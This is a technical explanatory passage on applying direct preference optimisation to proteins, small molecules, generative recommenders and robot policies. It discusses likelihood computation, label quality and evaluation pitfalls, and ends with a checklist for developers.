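An assay often yields only a few hundred measurements, which may be too few to retrain a model well. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, compared DPO with guidance, which leaves the generator unchanged. In guidance, a small network is trained on the labelled sequences to predict fitness (the measured property). As a diffusion model generates a new protein, the sampler uses these predictions to favour changes that should raise fitness. This is meant to approximate sampling from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the generator as the reference model and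 the predicted fitness as the reward. DPO targets the same kind of distribution by changing the model's weights.

The researchers gave each method 200 labelled sequences and repeated the experiment with ten different sets. They allowed changes at 15 positions in the enzyme TrpB and at all 119 positions in the fluorescent protein CreiLOV. Most forms of guidance produced fitter proteins than DPO while keeping the samples diverse. DPO did poorly on CreiLOV, and on TrpB it worked well with only one of five values of beta. Guidance also did better in a second experiment, in which the methods proposed 100 new sequences per round and learned from the results.

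The comparison put DPO at a disadvantage in several ways. The labelled sequences came from one of the diffusion models, so they were on-policy for that model but off-policy for the language model trained with DPO. Yang and colleagues varied beta but kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times the usual rate for large language models, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have helped. They did not try DPO on the diffusion models, so the results don't separate the effect of the training method from that of the type of generator.

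The fitness scores also came from networks trained on earlier laboratory data. The best CreiLOV designs averaged 66 mutations, far more than the variants used to train those networks, so the scores may be unreliable. Even so, guidance is a sensible first choice with a few hundred labels, since each experiment took only minutes and had one main setting to tune. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may do better with more data.

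### Physio-DPO: weighting pairs by energy

When a program can estimate a protein's energy, researchers can label as many pairs as they like. Lower energy means a more stable structure. Meng (2026), in *Physio-DPO*, objects that ordinary DPO ignores how much two proteins differ in energy, and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

$$-\Psi(\delta)\, \log \sigma(m), \qquad \Psi(\delta) = \lambda\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta - 50}{10}\right)$$

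Here $m$ is DPO's margin, δ is the energy gap between the two proteins, and λ is the maximum weight. When λ is 1, pairs with energy gaps of 30, 50 and 80 have weights of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.95. The weight changes how strongly a pair affects training, but not the margin at which its loss is lowest. RDPO instead uses ratings to set a target for the margin. If the policy could fit every pair perfectly, the weights would make no difference to the final result. They matter because fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and because training stops early.

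Meng built a dataset of a million pairs. A language model generated sequences, one program predicted their structures, and another estimated their energies. The rejected proteins included "hard negatives", for which the structure predictor was confident but the energy was poor. Meng then trained the 6.4-billion-parameter ProGen2-XL and generated 30,000 proteins with each method. In the table, a protein is foldable if the structure predictor's confidence is above 70 out of 100. The last column shows the average rank correlation between the model's log-likelihoods and real measurements in five laboratory datasets.

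| Method | Foldable | Correlation with laboratory measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% | 0.62 |
| SFT | 71.5% | 0.63 |
| PPO | 79.2% | 0.59 |
| DPO | 83.6% | 0.67 |
| Physio-DPO | 92.8% | 0.72 |

The choice of rejected proteins mattered more than the weighting. Removing the weights lowered foldability to 83.6%, and using random negatives instead of hard ones lowered it to 76.5%.

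The foldability results are hard to interpret because the confidence score used to measure foldability also helped to label the training pairs. This matters because PPO made far more proteins look foldable while making the model worse at predicting real measurements. The laboratory data are a more independent test, and Meng's method still beat DPO on them, though by a smaller margin. However, they test how well the model ranks existing variants, so someone would have to make the generated proteins to find out whether they fold.

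Most useful proteins need several properties at once, such as solubility and stability. *ProteinOPD* (2026) describes a way to train a model on several preferences while preserving its ability to generate plausible proteins, and reports that the method trains eight times as fast as reinforcement learning.

### Molecules: pairs from a computed score

Chemists can write a small molecule as a string of characters. In the common SMILES notation, ethanol is CCO. A left-to-right model trained on such strings can compute the exact likelihood of each one. But a molecule can have more than one string (OCC is also ethanol), so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its strings.

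Soon after DPO was published, Park, Sahni and colleagues (2023) applied it to two models in *Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models*. They sampled 100,000 molecules from each reference model, so the data were on-policy at the start of training, unlike most protein data. They used a program to label each molecule as good or bad, and the good ones served as the preferred examples.

In one experiment, a molecule passed if it had a suitable weight, few rings and none of 91 unwanted substructures. In the other, it passed if a classifier predicted that it would act against EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers. The team tested two models: an LSTM, which is an older kind of network, and a small GPT-style model. The table gives the figures before and after DPO.

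| Goal and model | Molecules that pass | Valid strings | Unique molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists' filters, LSTM | 53.2% → 87.2% | 99.5% → 99.4% | 99.5% → 98.6% |
| Chemists' filters, GPT | 51.7% → 92.7% | 99.5% → 99.4% | 99.5% → 99.2% |
| EGFR activity, LSTM | 9.6% → 60.2% | 95.5% → 95.1% | 94.2% → 87.1% |
| EGFR activity, GPT | 9.0% → 79.0% | 93.9% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 76.3% |

The filters are exact rules, so a molecule that passes them meets the goal. The EGFR result is much weaker evidence. The classifier correctly classified 95% of held-out compounds, but it classified 8% of the inactive ones as active. Before DPO, it classified about 9% of the generated molecules as active. If its false-positive rate was similar on generated molecules, most of the preferred examples may have been inactive. The same classifier then scored the trained models' output, so the rise to 79% could come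 from better molecules, from exploiting the classifier's mistakes, or from both.

The models also produced more repeated and invalid molecules in the EGFR experiment. Park and colleagues suspect this happened because only about 9% of the samples were positive examples, compared with about half for the filters.

Later projects use the comparisons differently. A 2025 method by Hou combines DPO with a curriculum that gradually introduces harder comparisons. POLO, from 2026, uses preferences to guide multi-turn reinforcement learning as it improves promising drug candidates.

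### When a score makes preference labels unnecessary

Park and colleagues worried that turning a continuous score into a binary label discards useful information. If the score is trustworthy, a developer can avoid this loss. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy's margin between two outputs equals the difference between their rewards, so training can aim for that difference directly:

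$$\big(m - (r_1 - r_2)\big)^2$$

If molecule C has a reward of 2 and molecule A has a reward of 0, the margin between them should be 2. DPO would use only the fact that C always wins, so it would keep increasing the margin. Pairing the molecules is still useful because it cancels the unknown normalising constant, but the preference label adds no information beyond the two scores.

A developer may not need to train the model on preferences. The original GPT model generates about 1.9 molecules on average for each one that passes the chemists' filters, and the trained model generates 1.1. Checking molecules against the filters is quick, so discarding the failures may be easier than training. For each molecule predicted to be active against EGFR, the original model generates 11 and the trained model 1.3, so training saves more, provided that the predictions are right.

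Training on pairs with small score gaps can be particularly harmful. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) generated four images per prompt, scored them, and trained with DPO on different selections of the six possible pairs. Using the pair with the largest gap worked best, using the pair with the smallest gap worked worst, and using all six was in between. The evidence that selecting pairs helps is weaker for proteins. Ferragu and colleagues cite one project in which selecting pairs by their distance in the rankings worked about as well as choosing them at random, and another in which a mix of pairs with large predicted differences in stability and pairs ten mutations apart did not improve on random pairs.

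Comparisons are the better choice when the scores have no common scale. One assay may report brightness and another the rate of a reaction, and the same assay can give different values in different laboratories. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (2025) therefore trains a fitness predictor to rank variants, comparing only variants from the same assay. This keeps the order without converting between units. Comparisons also make sense when a program orders candidates fairly well but exaggerates the differences between them.

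### Recommendations: the token that decides

Some recommendation systems now generate a short code, called a semantic ID, for the next item a user might want. They generate it one token at a time, like following a path down a tree, with the first token picking a broad group of items and each later token narrowing it. *Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026) compared the similarity of items with four-token codes. Items that shared only the first token had an average similarity of 0.740. Items that shared the other three tokens but not the first averaged 0.582, barely above the 0.570 for all items, so the same token means different things on different branches.

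Generative recommenders generate each item's code from left to right, so their likelihoods can be computed exactly. *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes how to guarantee valid output by allowing only tokens that continue the code of a real item. But DPO weights every token in the code equally in its margin, even though an early mistake sends the model to the wrong part of the catalogue.

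Li (2026), in *Aligning Where It Matters*, shows that the later tokens interfere with the decisive one in two ways. First, they can make the update too small. Suppose a preferred and a rejected item differ from the opening token onwards, and the four tokens contribute −0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to the margin. The total is 2, so DPO treats the pair as nearly learned and gives it a weight of 0.12. But the model still favours the wrong item at the opening token, which on its own would have a weight of 0.62. Second, all the tokens share the model's parameters, so an update in a direction that improves the later tokens can make the opening one worse.

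Li's solution, Critical-Branch DPO, trains only at the point where the two codes first differ. If they share the tokens $c$ and then continue with $w$ and $l$, the loss in its simplest form is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x, c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x, c)} \right)$$

Both tokens now follow the same context, so the comparison is fair, and Li proves that the update increases the critical margin. The method improved recommendations on KuaiRec and KuaiRand-1K, two public datasets from a video app, for systems built on language models and for others. Its disadvantage is that a pair doesn't train the model on the tokens after the split, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned to choose well within the branch.

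The same problem affects other structured outputs. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that when a model extracts facts from a document into a fixed format, part of the DPO update goes to field names and repeated formatting that don't affect whether the facts are right.

DPO can fail to improve a recommender even when its loss needs no adjustment. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) gives each creator on a platform a single token, so there are no later tokens to interfere and standard DPO applies. Neither DPO nor the self-distillation methods tested improved on SFT.

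Clicks can be poor preference labels for recommendation models. They show what people chose from the items on display, so a user who didn't click on an item may never have seen it. Choices also depend on circumstances. If users click on umbrellas during a wet month, a model may learn that they like umbrellas regardless of the weather. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* reports that DPO tends to amplify such misleading correlations, which makes recommendations worse when conditions change.

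### Robots: continuous actions and whole trajectories

A robot's action is usually a set of continuous numbers, such as the speeds of its joints. How hard it is to compute the likelihood depends on the policy. Some policies round each number to one of a fixed set of tokens, and can then use the same sum as a language model. Others output a bell curve for each number. If both models' curves have the same standard deviation $s$, the log ratio for an action $a$ is

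$$\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = \frac{(a - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2 - (a - \mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

where μ and μ_ref are the centres of the two curves. Suppose the recorded action is 0.5, the reference model's curve is centred on 0.4, the policy's is centred on 0.45, and $s$ is 0.1. The log ratio is then (0.01 − 0.0025)/0.02 = 0.375. A ten-second recording with 50 actions per second adds up 500 such terms, so a tiny change to each action can produce a very large margin.

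A bell curve fits poorly when there are two good ways to act. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two paths hits it. Many recent policies therefore generate actions by diffusion or by flow matching, a related method in which the network predicts the velocity that carries random noise towards a finished output. A flow model has an exact likelihood, but computing it requires tracing the output back to noise and tracking how the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it. DPO would have to do this four times for every pair.

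*MIRA* (2026) avoids the calculation. It trains a flow model to generate videos of hands handling objects. The model controls no robot, but it is the same kind of generator. The training loss is essentially Diffusion-DPO's, with the error in the predicted velocity replacing the error in the predicted noise, so it can also fall while the trained model gets worse on both the preferred and the rejected video. The trained and reference models are compared using the same noise and the same point in the flow for both videos, which removes some of the randomness from the comparison.

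Preferences over whole trajectories bring another difficulty. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge compares two clips by adding up the rewards of their separate moments:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \sigma\!\left( \sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t r(s_t^2, a_t^2) \right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the action at moment $t$. The formula worked well for clips of one or two seconds but is less plausible for longer tasks. Suppose a robot carries a cup smoothly for nine steps, earning 1 point for each, and then drops it and loses 5. A slower robot earns 0.3 points in each of ten steps and delivers the cup. The totals are 4 and 3, so the formula predicts that judges will prefer the robot that dropped the cup 73% of the time. Real judges would mostly look at whether the cup arrived. Fitting their choices requires a much larger penalty for the drop,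 which the reward model can learn only if the comparisons include enough drops.

Luck can distort these comparisons, as it does for software agents, because an object may slip in one attempt and not in the next. Repeating each attempt several times would average out some of this luck, but trials on real robots are slow and can damage equipment. Shorter clips that start from the same position are easier to judge fairly, but they can miss later consequences.

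### A checklist for a new domain

Developers can make most of these checks before any preference training, using the starting model and a small sample of the data.

| Question | How to check | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the labels come from? | Repeat some measurements or judgements, and compare the variation with the gaps between paired outputs | Remove or down-weight pairs with gaps smaller than the noise; if the scores have a trustworthy scale, train on them directly |
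| Are the model's samples valid? | Generate about a thousand outputs and count the ones that are malformed, impossible or repeated, then do the same after training | Restrict generation to valid outputs, or do more supervised fine-tuning first |
| Are the likelihoods exact? | On a problem small enough to list every output, see whether the probabilities add up to one | Use an approximation suited to the model, with the same masks or noise for the policy and the reference model, or use guidance |
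| Do the data cover the target? | Compare the reference model's likelihoods for the stored outputs with those for its own samples, and see whether any stored outputs come close to the goal | Fine-tune on related examples, then label new samples from the current policy |
| What independent test of quality exists? | Find a measurement that played no part in labelling, training or choosing a checkpoint | Set aside part of the budget for laboratory tests, physical trials or expert review |
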